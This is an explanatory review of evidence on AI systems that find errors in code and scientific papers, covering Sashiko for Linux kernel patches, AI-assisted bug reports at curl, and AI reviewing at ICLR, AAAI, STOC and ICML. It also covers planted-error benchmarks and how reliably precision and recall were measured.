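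To reduce false alarms, Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix through tests. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either changed nothing or broke something. Averaged over the five models, false alarms fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, while misses rose slightly in most cases. But the filter used the benchmark's own tests, and running those alone would have cleared nearly all the correct programs. On a real pull request, the project's tests have often passed before review begins, so the filter would depend on new tests written by a model.

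### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Some maintainers have tested AI reviewers on their own projects. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, send proposed changes, called patches, to mailing lists. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced a system that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch on the main list and several other lists. Google, where Roman Gushchin works, pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the project. According to the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the model examines each patch in seven separate stages, including one for memory errors and one for security. Later stages merge duplicate concerns, check the remaining ones against the code and write an email.

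Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs. The faulty commits were identified from the "Fixes:" tags that kernel developers often add to a bug fix to name the commit that introduced the bug. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Gushchin credits better models, prompts and review stages. Because these are real bugs that developers confirmed by fixing them, the result is better evidence about recall than a test on inserted bugs would be.

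Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, and Sashiko found about half of them, which supports using it alongside human reviewers. The test can't show whether Sashiko is better than human reviewers overall, because it leaves out the bugs they caught before a patch was merged, and nobody knows how many of those Sashiko would have found. The Linux Foundation's suggestion that Sashiko is in some sense already above the human level therefore doesn't follow from this result.

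The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The Linux Foundation puts the rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most false alarms as a grey zone. It doesn't give the number of reviews checked or make clear whether the rate is per comment. Gushchin asked for a collection of patches known to be perfect, which would make false alarms easier to count. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel maintainer, replied in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (2026) that he wasn't sure the kernel had any. He found Sashiko useful and planned to fix bugs it had reported in his own work, but thought it too noisy to send reviews by email yet.

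By May 2026, maintainers disagreed widely about how many of Sashiko's findings were false. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, estimated 80–90%. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that 80–90% of the findings he had seen were true, and that he trusted Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews. Both figures were rough impressions rather than counts. The maintainers may also have seen reviews of different kinds of code. Krummrich (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, thought that Sashiko did a decent job on C code but was not quite as good on Rust.

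The term "false alarm" may also have different meanings. Sashiko reads both the patch and the code around it. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) raises the possibility that Sashiko reports old bugs to people who merely edited nearby code, then reports them again to the next person. Such a comment is correct, but its recipient could reasonably regard it as noise.

The hit rate also depends on whether it is measured per review or per comment. In an exchange described in the same article, the maintainer Andrew Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%, and Stoakes pointed out that this was per review, not per comment. If 100 reviews have three comments each, and 60 of those reviews have exactly one comment that identifies a real bug while the other 40 have none, the hit rate is 60% per review but 20% per comment.

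### AI bug reports and AI analysers at curl

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have received both very bad and very good bug reports from people using AI. Until the end of January 2026, the project paid rewards for reports of security vulnerabilities. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, 20 reports arrived in the first weeks of the year, seven of them within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, and checking them took a long time. The project ended the rewards and, in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blamed the incentive to make up problems in bad faith. AI makes such reports easy to write, but Stenberg, curl's lead developer, notes in his slides that people also produce bad reports without it.

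Other people's AI-assisted reports were far better. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison quotes Stenberg calling a long list of possible faults, which Joshua Rogers had compiled using several AI tools, "truly awesome findings". Stenberg had already made 22 fixes and had more than twice as many items left to check. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg estimates that AI analysers led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities.

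Curl's developers had already checked the code with conventional analysers for years. Those tools need to build the program first, and curl has so many optional parts that nobody can build every combination. An AI tool can read all the source code without building it, and *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) gives this as one main reason it found so much more. Stenberg's slides add that AI tools also detect contradictions between comments and code, and code that departs from a network protocol's specification.

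Most of these fixes came from scans of existing code, which isn't pre-review. Curl also uses GitHub's Copilot and Augment Code on new pull requests. Stenberg credits them with keeping out some new bugs but says the project still merges others. His figures don't include how many findings developers rejected or how many bugs the tools missed, so they can't be used to calculate precision or recall.

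In his slides, Stenberg warns that even the good tools can easily produce too many issues to handle, and that a person still has to filter, assess and fix them. When Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl in 2026, its report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. Stenberg, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, found the word a little amusing because the AI itself had called them confirmed.

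## The ICLR 2025 review feedback agent

At ICLR 2025, an AI system called the Review Feedback Agent commented on human-written reviews, not on the papers. It read a review together with the paper and privately suggested changes to the reviewer before the paper's authors saw the review. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), some of whom were also program chairs of the conference, describe a randomised trial of the agent on about half of the conference's reviews in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* The trial provides good evidence about how reviewers respond to such suggestions, but very little about whether an AI can find errors in a paper.

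### How the agent worked

Before the trial, Zou's *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* listed three targets for the agent: vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. If a reviewer wrote only that some results seemed brittle, the agent would ask why and how the authors could address it. If a reviewer complained that something was missing when it was in the paper, the agent would quote the passage and ask whether it resolved the complaint. If a reviewer wrote an insult, the agent would suggest rewording it.

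The developers built the agent from five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet because a single call hadn't produced feedback that was both good and correctly formatted. Two "actors" each read the review and the paper and drafted a list of suggestions. An "aggregator" merged the lists and kept the better version of any duplicate. A "critic" checked the quotations and factual claims against the paper and deleted suggestions that were petty or merely praised the reviewer. A "formatter" paired each remaining suggestion with the comment it referred to.

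The feedback then had to pass four automated "reliability tests", which checked that it did more than praise the reviewer, addressed the reviewer and not the paper's authors, added something to what the reviewer had written, and had the right format. If it failed any test, the system reran the whole pipeline, and after a second failure it posted nothing. Each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

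None of the four tests checks whether the feedback is true. Thakkar and colleagues present them as a way to reduce the risk of hallucination, but a critical, well-formatted suggestion based on a misreading of the paper could pass them all. Only the critic was meant to check accuracy, and it was the same model that had written the drafts.

The developers had refined the prompts on 50 poor reviews from ICLR 2024 until they were satisfied with the feedback on all 50. Because they tuned the prompts to those reviews, this success is weak evidence that the feedback would be good on new reviews.

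### The randomised trial

The organisers randomly split the papers into three equal groups. They selected none of the reviews in the first group for feedback, half in the second and all in the third. This selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews and left 22,364 as controls. The agent ran an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review. It posted feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews, usually with three or four suggestions. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

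The other 3,521 selected reviews got no feedback. The agent found nothing to improve in 2,692 of them, and its feedback on 829 failed the reliability tests twice. Together they are 15.7% of the selected reviews. Thakkar and colleagues give this share as less than 8%, but 7.9% is their share of all reviews. The share matters because most of the trial's results compare all selected reviews, including those that got no feedback, with the controls. If being selected had no effect on reviews that got no feedback, the average effect on those that did get it was about 19% larger than these comparisons show.

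Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the controls. This comparison isn't strictly randomised, because it leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but that the agent rated good enough without it, while similar reviews remain among the controls. If reviewers had updated the 3,521 omitted reviews at the control rate, the update rate for all selected reviews would be about 24%, still far above 9.4%.

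The other main results were:

| Outcome | Selected for feedback | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of a review before the authors saw it | 21 words | 7 words |
| Average length of the authors' rebuttal | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's replies | 116 words | 110 words |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The differences in length are statistically significant, but the difference in acceptance is not. For acceptance, the first column covers papers with at least one selected review and the second covers papers with none. With groups of this size, the result is compatible with anything from a very slight fall in the acceptance rate to a rise of about three percentage points. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later experiment at ICML 2026, found that allowing reviewers limited help from language models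 made reviews 5.5–7% longer and had almost no effect on decisions.

*Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, ICLR's summary of the results by Zou and Thakkar, highlights that reviewers who updated their reviews after feedback added 80 words on average. That isn't the effect of the feedback, because these reviewers chose to update, and those who submitted early were more likely to do so. The randomised comparison gives an effect of 14 words per review selected for feedback, or about 17 per review that received it.

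Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals as a sign of engagement, perhaps because authors could respond more fully to clearer reviews. The rebuttals could also be longer simply because the revised reviews contained more requests, which take more words to answer whether or not they improve the paper.

#### Suggestions that reviewers used

Reviewers incorporated 12,222 of the agent's 69,836 suggestions, or 17.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also made the suggestions, produced this count by comparing the two versions of each updated review. The researchers checked the model's judgments against their own labels for 222 suggestions. They had labelled 90 as unused, and the model counted 13 of those as used, but on a second look they decided that the model had been right about 8 of the 13. Even if all their original labels were correct, the total would be only about 8% too high.

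As with review bots on pull requests, reviewers may accept a suggestion that is wrong, or accept it without much thought. One reviewer had criticised a paper for testing its method only on image classification. The agent proposed two questions about object detection and segmentation, and the reviewer added both to the review word for word. Zou had promised that the agent would not write reviews. The reviewer did choose to include the questions, but the paper's authors still received two questions written by an AI. The following year, ICLR ran two detectors on all reviews to find those that were entirely AI-generated, rather than those with a few pasted sentences, and told area chairs which ones both detectors had flagged.

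### What the trial shows about accuracy

A survey of evaluation methods, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), distinguishes between the quality of a complete review, the correctness of its criticisms and the effects of feedback. The ICLR trial mainly measured the effects of feedback. Thakkar and colleagues didn't have experts judge a random sample of the suggestions, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. A false alarm could be a request to clarify a comment that was already clear, or a claim that the paper answered a question when it didn't.

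The agent came closest to detecting errors when it looked for reviewers' misunderstandings of the paper. It was instructed to comment on a misunderstanding only if it was certain that the reviewer was wrong and could quote the relevant passage exactly. Thakkar and colleagues report that it rarely made such comments. When they had a model sort the agent's suggestions into five themes, none of the themes concerned misunderstandings, and nearly half of the suggestions asked reviewers to clarify a concern about methods. Requiring certainty should keep false alarms low, but it also causes the agent to miss some misunderstandings. The trial did not measure how often either type of mistake occurred.

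In one of the few published examples, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed out that the paper already had a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then replaced the question with a new one about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Reviewers probably made many more mistakes of this kind. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,267 review comments by humans and AI and used experts' judgements to label those that misstated what the paper under review said. Such errors appeared in 4.8% of comments on natural language processing papers and 2.5% of comments on natural science papers. If these rates also held at ICLR and a typical review made ten comments, reviewers would make one such error for every two to four reviews.

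The agent's caution was still reasonable, because even much newer models are poor at finding these errors. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the full paper and asked how likely each comment was to be correct. It rated a correct comment above a mistaken one only 63–68% of the time, depending on the field, where guessing would give 50%. When it answered without reasoning first, its score on the language processing papers fell to 49%. Song and colleagues' own method splits each comment into claims and has a cheaper model check them against the paper. This roughly halves the cost but is about as accurate as GPT-5.5.

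Because mistaken comments are rare, a checker this weak would raise mostly false alarms if it flagged comments freely. Suppose it flagged 30% of mistaken comments and 15% of correct ones, which is about what a score in the low 60s allows. If 48 of 1,000 comments were mistaken, it would flag about 14 of those and 143 correct ones. Reviewers would get about ten unjustified corrections for every justified one, and many would soon stop reading them.

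The developers designed the agent to improve the points a reviewer had already made, not to add new ones, and instructed it to ignore the reviewer's summary of the paper and any praise. If a reviewer praised a proof that had a fatal gap, the agent was supposed to not comment, even if the underlying model could have found the gap. The trial therefore didn't test whether the agent could find errors in papers. It provides no miss rate for them, and the lack of a clear effect on acceptance isn't evidence that AI can't find them.

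### The 89% preference for revised reviews

To test whether the feedback made reviews better, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar told the conference's community that the feedback had "improved review quality in 89% of the cases".

Thakkar and colleagues based the 89% figure on cases that were not typical. They chose only reviews that had received three or four suggestions and whose reviewers had adopted more than 60% of them. Almost three-quarters of the reviews that got feedback did not change, so the feedback can't have improved them.

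The comparison also left out the control group. Reviewers updated 2,103 of the control reviews without any feedback, and presumably most of those revisions were improvements too. If the researchers had preferred the revised version in, say, 80% of those cases, the agent's feedback would account for much less of the improvement.

The revised reviews were probably also longer, and people tend to rate longer reviews more highly even when the extra text is useless. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) showed this in a randomised experiment with reviews from NeurIPS 2022. They padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755, for example by repeating the summary and copying in the paper's abstract. They then showed 458 reviewers and area chairs either the original or the padded version of one review, each for a paper they had not handled.

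The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, and the originals averaged 3.73. A randomly chosen rating of a padded review is higher than a randomly chosen rating of an original 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. The effect was strongest when evaluators rated whether the review covered everything it should, although the padding added no new points. In a later conference abstract on the experiment, Goldberg and colleagues warn that this bias can distort results about language models in peer review, citing the ICLR trial.

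Length alone probably doesn't explain the 89%. Reviewers who updated added about 80 words on average, far fewer than the 487 in the padding experiment, and some of the additions in the published examples were specific. One reviewer had objected in a single sentence to an assumption behind three theorems, then added references to earlier work that did without it. But the 64% and 89% figures aren't directly comparable, because the ICLR researchers saw both versions of each review and Goldberg and colleagues' participants saw only one. Nobody knows what the preference would have been if the revisions had been the same length as the originals.

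In a fairer test, experts would do a blind evaluation of reviews drawn at random from the selected and control groups, whether or not the reviewers had updated them. The experts could also count correct and incorrect criticisms instead of giving an overall preference, because a more specific review isn't necessarily more correct. A reviewer who misunderstood a method can add detail to a mistaken criticism.

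### What reviewers thought of the feedback

Zou had announced an anonymous survey of authors, reviewers and area chairs, but Thakkar and colleagues report no results from it. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent survey of 51 reviewers who had received the feedback and interviews with nine of them.

Their opinions were lukewarm. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, they rated the statement that the feedback was relevant at 4.51 on average and the statement that they would use such a tool again at 4.49. Their ratings of the feedback's usefulness (4.24) and constructiveness (3.88) didn't differ significantly from neutral. The results for relevance and future use were statistically significant on their own, but wouldn't be after a standard correction for testing ten statements.

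Of the 51, 40 said they had intended to revise their review, and 29 (57%) said they did. This is more than twice the 26.6% in the trial, which suggests the survey attracted unusually engaged reviewers. Chen and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and flyers at the conference, and more than half had no education beyond master's level. Respondents may also have misremembered or exaggerated what they did several months earlier.

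Most reviewers who described their revisions added explanations, made their wording clearer or gave authors more concrete advice. One reported changing some language but no decisions, which fits the lack of a clear effect on acceptance in the trial. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, though the correlation was modest (−0.30). They may have been too confident in their first drafts, or their reviews may have needed less work.

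The complaints include some apparent false alarms. One reviewer said the agent had missed the action already suggested in the review and had asked for other, unhelpful ones. Another had asked the authors for an additional experiment and explained why it was needed, and the agent suggested also asking why they hadn't done it. These examples come from too few reviewers to show how often such mistakes happened.

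Interviewees complained more often that the suggestions were too general. One said that being told to be more detailed was no use without an explanation of how. Another compared the feedback to a checklist. The agent had read the paper, but its instructions were to be brief and not to add new points, so some of this vagueness came from the design.

The feedback also arrived after reviewers had submitted their reviews, and one interviewee said he wouldn't revise a review once he had finished writing it. Several doubted that more detail was worth the effort. One said he didn't find the feedback very useful but added two or three sentences to a 200-word review because of it, which would have counted in the trial as an updated and longer review.

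The interviewees wanted help with harder parts of reviewing, such as finding earlier work that a paper repeats. One also suggested that an AI should check reviewers' factual claims for area chairs, who may be too busy to tell true comments from baseless complaints. The ICLR agent did this only when certain, and it sent the result to the reviewer who had made the mistake, not the area chair.

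## AI reviews at AAAI-26 and author feedback at ICML 2026

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence was the first major conference to give every paper under full review an AI-written review. Its system criticised the papers themselves, whereas ICLR's earlier agent had commented on human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI's system worked, what authors and reviewers thought of it, and how many planted errors it found. A few months later, ICML offered authors an AI tool that sent its comments only to them. Most of the evidence about both systems comes from questionnaires rather than checks of the comments.

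### How the AAAI-26 system worked

AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and 22,977 of them entered full review in autumn 2025. In the first phase, each paper got at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review. Senior committee members used these reviews to decide which papers went on to a second phase. There, additional people reviewed each paper, and authors could reply to all the reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewer.

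The system first converted each paper's PDF into structured text, because in early tests the language model had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. OpenAI's GPT-5 then worked through five stages with both versions in front of it:

| Stage | What the model examined | Extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim | None |
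| Presentation | Clarity and organisation | None |
| Evaluations | Comparison methods, datasets, metrics and statistics | Python |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Python |
| Significance | Related work, novelty and missing comparisons | Web search |

Each stage also received the results of the stages before it. The model then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and wrote a final version. The instructions for the significance stage limited the model to published work and excluded preprints. This keeps out unreviewed claims but could also make the model miss very recent competing work, which machine-learning researchers often post as preprints long before publication.

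A second model, o4-mini, checked the finished reviews for offensive language, bias, missing sections and anything that revealed the authors' identities, and the researchers read the reviews it flagged. Because o4-mini didn't receive the papers, it couldn't check whether the criticisms were true, so their accuracy depended on GPT-5 catching its own mistakes.

Biswas and colleagues checked whether the works cited in the reviews exist. In a random sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, they found one faulty citation, which gave the wrong venue for a real paper. Invented references were therefore very rare, but the check doesn't show whether the cited works supported what the reviews said about them.

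The system produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, so the total was below $23,000. OpenAI covered the cost with donated credits.

### What authors and reviewers thought

Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review they had access to, whether a person or the AI had written it. They rated their agreement with each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The conference received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. In the table below, a positive number means that AI reviews did better on average and a negative number means that they did worse:

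| Quality of the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoided wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoided technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
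| Avoided overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents thought the AI found more errors in the papers and also made more errors itself. Both can be true, since a reviewer that makes many comments has more chances to find errors and to make them.

Of those who rated AI reviews, 53.9% judged them useful in the pilot and 20.2% did not, while 57.8% said they had expected to find them useful. Among committee members, who include the reviewers, 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Almost as many (46.6%) agreed that it had found problems that a human would have had difficulty catching. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that the AI had raised important points that the human reviews left out, and 37.6% disagreed.

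Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. A correct criticism would change nothing if a human reviewer had already made it, so the low figure isn't evidence of inaccuracy. It also doesn't show how much the AI reviews affected decisions, because every paper in full review received one and there was no control group like the one in the ICLR trial.

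In 320 written comments, the most frequent complaint specific to the pilot was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. People also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and a shallow understanding of the paper's field.

### Why the survey doesn't measure accuracy

The questionnaire asked people whether a review "made technical errors", but nobody checked their answers. A committee member may not have worked through the proof that the AI criticised. Authors know their own papers best, but they may be especially reluctant to accept that they have made a mistake.

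Authors also had more reason to resent the human reviews, because human reviewers gave scores that could get a paper rejected and the AI did not. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But Biswas and colleagues found that authors of both accepted and rejected papers rated the AI reviews as more thorough, so disappointment over rejection can't be the whole explanation.

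Every AI review was labelled as such, so a respondent's general opinion of AI could raise or lower the rating. Long reviews may also have received higher ratings because of the bias that Goldberg and colleagues found when they padded reviews with useless text. Participation was voluntary, and even if each of the 2,009 responses about AI reviews concerned a different paper, they would cover less than 9% of the papers.

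The mix of respondents also complicates the overall comparison. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and the table pools all respondents. If authors gave every review a 0 for thoroughness and committee members gave every review a 1, AI reviews would average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, even though nobody rated the two kinds differently. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group, and those comparisons are more reliable than the pooled ones.

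*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) avoids the problem of labels by using blind judging. It compared reviews of 124 draft papers by Claude Opus 4.8 and by well-paid academics. GPT-5.5 judged the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which were which. The AI reviews scored better on every measure, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews' rate.

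That seems to contradict the AAAI respondents, who thought the AI made more technical errors than people did. The difference could be because Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than GPT-5 or because the papers came from different fields, but it could also depend on whether errors are counted per review or per claim. A long review can contain more errors than a short one even if a smaller share of its claims is wrong, so someone asked whether a review "made technical errors" might reasonably rate the AI worse.

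### The AAAI system on planted errors

Biswas and colleagues also built a benchmark called SPECS, named after the five review stages. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference whose source files were available online and used GPT-5.4 to plant five kinds of errors in the files, such as a missing comparison that the paper needed or a misinterpretation of data. The researchers kept an edit only if it matched the right lines of the source and the paper still compiled. This gave 783 altered papers, each with one planted error.

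They ran the full system and a simple baseline, which requested a review with a single prompt, on each altered paper. A language model then judged whether each review explicitly identified the planted error. Two people checked 40 of its judgments, and both agreed with all but one.

Two other people independently judged whether 35 of the planted errors were serious enough for a reviewer to report. The last column shows how many both considered serious enough.

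| Kind of error | Planted errors | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Missed by the full system | Worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 33% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 43% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% | 25% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 55% | 3 of 7 |
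| All | 783 | 43% | 64% | 36% | 22 of 35 |

The full system beat the single prompt on every kind of error, most clearly on story errors. It missed about a quarter of the correctness errors. This miss rate is the easiest to interpret because nearly all the sampled correctness errors were real faults that a reviewer should report. The miss rates for presentation and significance errors are less informative, since a sensible reviewer might have noticed many of them and left them out as trivial.

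The final review left out some errors that earlier stages had found. The significance stage on its own found 82 of the 154 significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 69, so at least 13 were lost when the system condensed its notes. Better editing might recover them without a better model.

SPECS didn't count false alarms, so a system that wrote more would tend to score higher. This matters because the system's users complained about length and nitpicking. The 64% also comes from errors that one OpenAI model inserted for another to find, and the second model may detect these more easily than mistakes made by researchers.

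### The Paper Assistant Tool at STOC and ICML

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) comments on a paper before its authors submit it. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) explains that running a model on the same paper many times finds more errors but also produces so many false ones that the real errors are hard to pick out. If each run lists ten possible problems and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a critical error, ten runs give the author about 100 items to check, of which perhaps one is a critical error.

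PAT instead divides the paper into overlapping segments, such as the theory and the experiments, and uses more computing power on the difficult ones. Separate agents review each segment with the whole paper as context. Another agent merges their reports, removes duplicates, and uses Google Search to look for invented papers or theorems.

Google first offered its Paper Assistant Tool to STOC authors in November 2025. That version concentrated on proofs. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that more than 80% of submitted papers had been opted in by the end of the experiment. The version for ICML in January 2026 also examined experiments and reviewed about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour each. Both versions ran on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

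#### What authors reported fixing

Authors' answers to the two surveys included the following:

| Answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92% |
| It improved the paper's clarity or readability | 85% | 87% |
| It found a significant theory gap that took more than an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |
| It led to new experiments | Not reported | 31% |
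| Its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 56% | 65% |

The ICML percentages for theory gaps and new experiments cover only authors whose papers contained theory or experiments. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that theory gaps were more common at ICML because its authors hold their proofs to a lower standard than theory specialists do. The tool also changed between the two conferences, which may account for part of the difference.

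Some of the repairs were large. One author had applied a tool incorrectly for months, and fixing the mistake meant changing or adding seven or eight pages of technical content. In another paper, PAT found an invalid proof of a simple but true lemma, and the authors replaced the proof. Vijay Vazirani, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, credited PAT with finding a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm just before the deadline. More often, PAT caught slips such as missing absolute-value signs and inequalities that pointed the wrong way.

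These accounts are better evidence than helpfulness ratings, because an author who rewrites a proof has presumably confirmed that the old one was faulty. But they don't cover the errors that PAT missed.

Google's two reports on ICML give different figures for how many authors found the feedback helpful. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 73.3% of 869 respondents, about 637 people, rated it "Very" or "Mostly" helpful. The later paper reports 90.7% of 733, or about 665. Leaving out responses can't increase the number of satisfied authors, so the two reports must have counted the answers differently. The later paper may have included a milder answer, so the lower figure is safer to use.

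Google also tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, which had led to corrections or retractions. PAT, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 26 of the errors, while a single run of the same model found 16. The conference pilots used an older model. The test didn't count false alarms.

#### What authors called wrong

Only 56% of STOC respondents and 65% of ICML respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded. Jayaram and colleagues call this a strong positive result, but more than a third of the respondents in each survey didn't rate the feedback that highly. The answers can't be converted into a false-alarm rate per comment, because "mostly" could mean 60% or 95% of the comments.

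At STOC, 93% of respondents still called the feedback very or mostly helpful. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% found the feedback helpful but did not consider it mostly grounded.

Authors most often reported three kinds of fault in PAT's feedback: wrong dates or outdated knowledge, misread PDFs, and claims that correct proofs were wrong. Jayaram and colleagues report that better search and PDF conversion have dealt with the first two but that they are still working on the third. STOC's *Experimental Program* had warned authors that the tool might flag arguments that relied on results specialists use without citing, because it didn't know those results.

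Google then improved PAT's search and fact-checking, according to Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*. When ICLR adopted the tool in September 2026, it reported that 54.4% of NeurIPS respondents had seen "an improvement in performance", but did not explain what they had compared. None of the conferences has published a count of correct and incorrect comments.

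### How the recipient changes the cost of a false alarm

PAT gives its feedback to authors, who know their own paper well and can discard a false alarm without consequences. In *ICML Experimental Program using Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues warned authors that the tool might flag correct statements and miss real flaws, and made them responsible for checking its feedback. They also argued that a mistaken objection can be useful, because a reviewer might raise the same one and the author can answer it in advance.

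If PAT lists ten problems, only one of them real, and the author needs ten minutes to dismiss each of the others, the author spends an hour and a half on false alarms to find one error. That is worthwhile if the error would have invalidated the main theorem, but not if it was a typo. An author who lacks the time or confidence to check properly may do worse and introduce an error into a correct proof.

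At AAAI-26, the same ten comments would have reached the people who decided whether the paper went on to the second phase. These people knew the work less well than its authors and had many papers to handle. According to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, authors could rebut the AI review, and human reviewers would read the reply. But authors could reply only if their paper survived the first phase. If a senior committee member believed a false claim about a proof and rejected the paper in the first phase, the authors would learn of the claim only with the rejection. The survey doesn't show whether or how often this happened.

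Tools for authors can therefore raise more false alarms if they also find more errors, while a review that informs a decision needs higher precision. For its 2027 conference, AAAI has kept the AI review but lets reviewers see it only after they have submitted their own. This prevents a false alarm from influencing a reviewer's initial review, though it may still sway the reviewer in the later discussion.

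Private feedback creates a different problem for later reviewers. Jayaram and colleagues point out that a tool that removes obvious mistakes can make a weak paper look stronger than it is. Reviewers often read the rest of a paper more closely when they see careless errors, and they would have to find the deeper problems without that warning.

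## Papers with planted errors

Unlike the conference surveys, tests with planted errors can show how many errors an AI reviewer misses. AAAI's organisers ran such a test on their own system. In four other tests from late 2025 and 2026, the best AI reviewer found 60% to 81% of the planted errors. The tests provide less evidence about false alarms, and it is uncertain how well the detection rates apply to researchers' own mistakes.

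### How the errors got into the papers

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review). Fifteen were astrophysics papers from one day in April 2026, and fifteen were machine-learning papers from one day in July. All the models tested were trained on data from before those dates, so none could have memorised the originals.

A language model edited the papers' source files to introduce four types of error at three levels of severity. Examples of the mildest and most severe levels are:

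| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A figure quoted from an earlier paper rises from 14.3% to 16.5% | An upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | A count of galaxies in a table falls from 47,279 to 47,269 | The abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies, but the rest of the paper mentions 14 |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A formula adds a mass to a pure number |
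| General issues | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The abstract says that a method's cost grows steeply, but the paper says that it grows mildly |

Each altered copy contained one error of each type. Keeping the number to four made the copy more like an ordinary paper.

The other three tests covered different fields. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing some sentences and deleting others. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and pure mathematics, but ran the most expensive models on only 24 of those papers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues tested their own checker, in which GPT-5 lists a paper's mistakes and a second GPT-5 call removes those that look like false alarms. They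 planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-written.

| Papers | Planted errors | Best AI reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 astrophysics preprints | 177 | Skepthical | 71% |
| 15 machine-learning preprints | 180 | GPT-5.5 with long instructions | 81% |
| 10 psychology papers | 100 | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| 24 papers from eight fields | Median of 46 per paper | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% |
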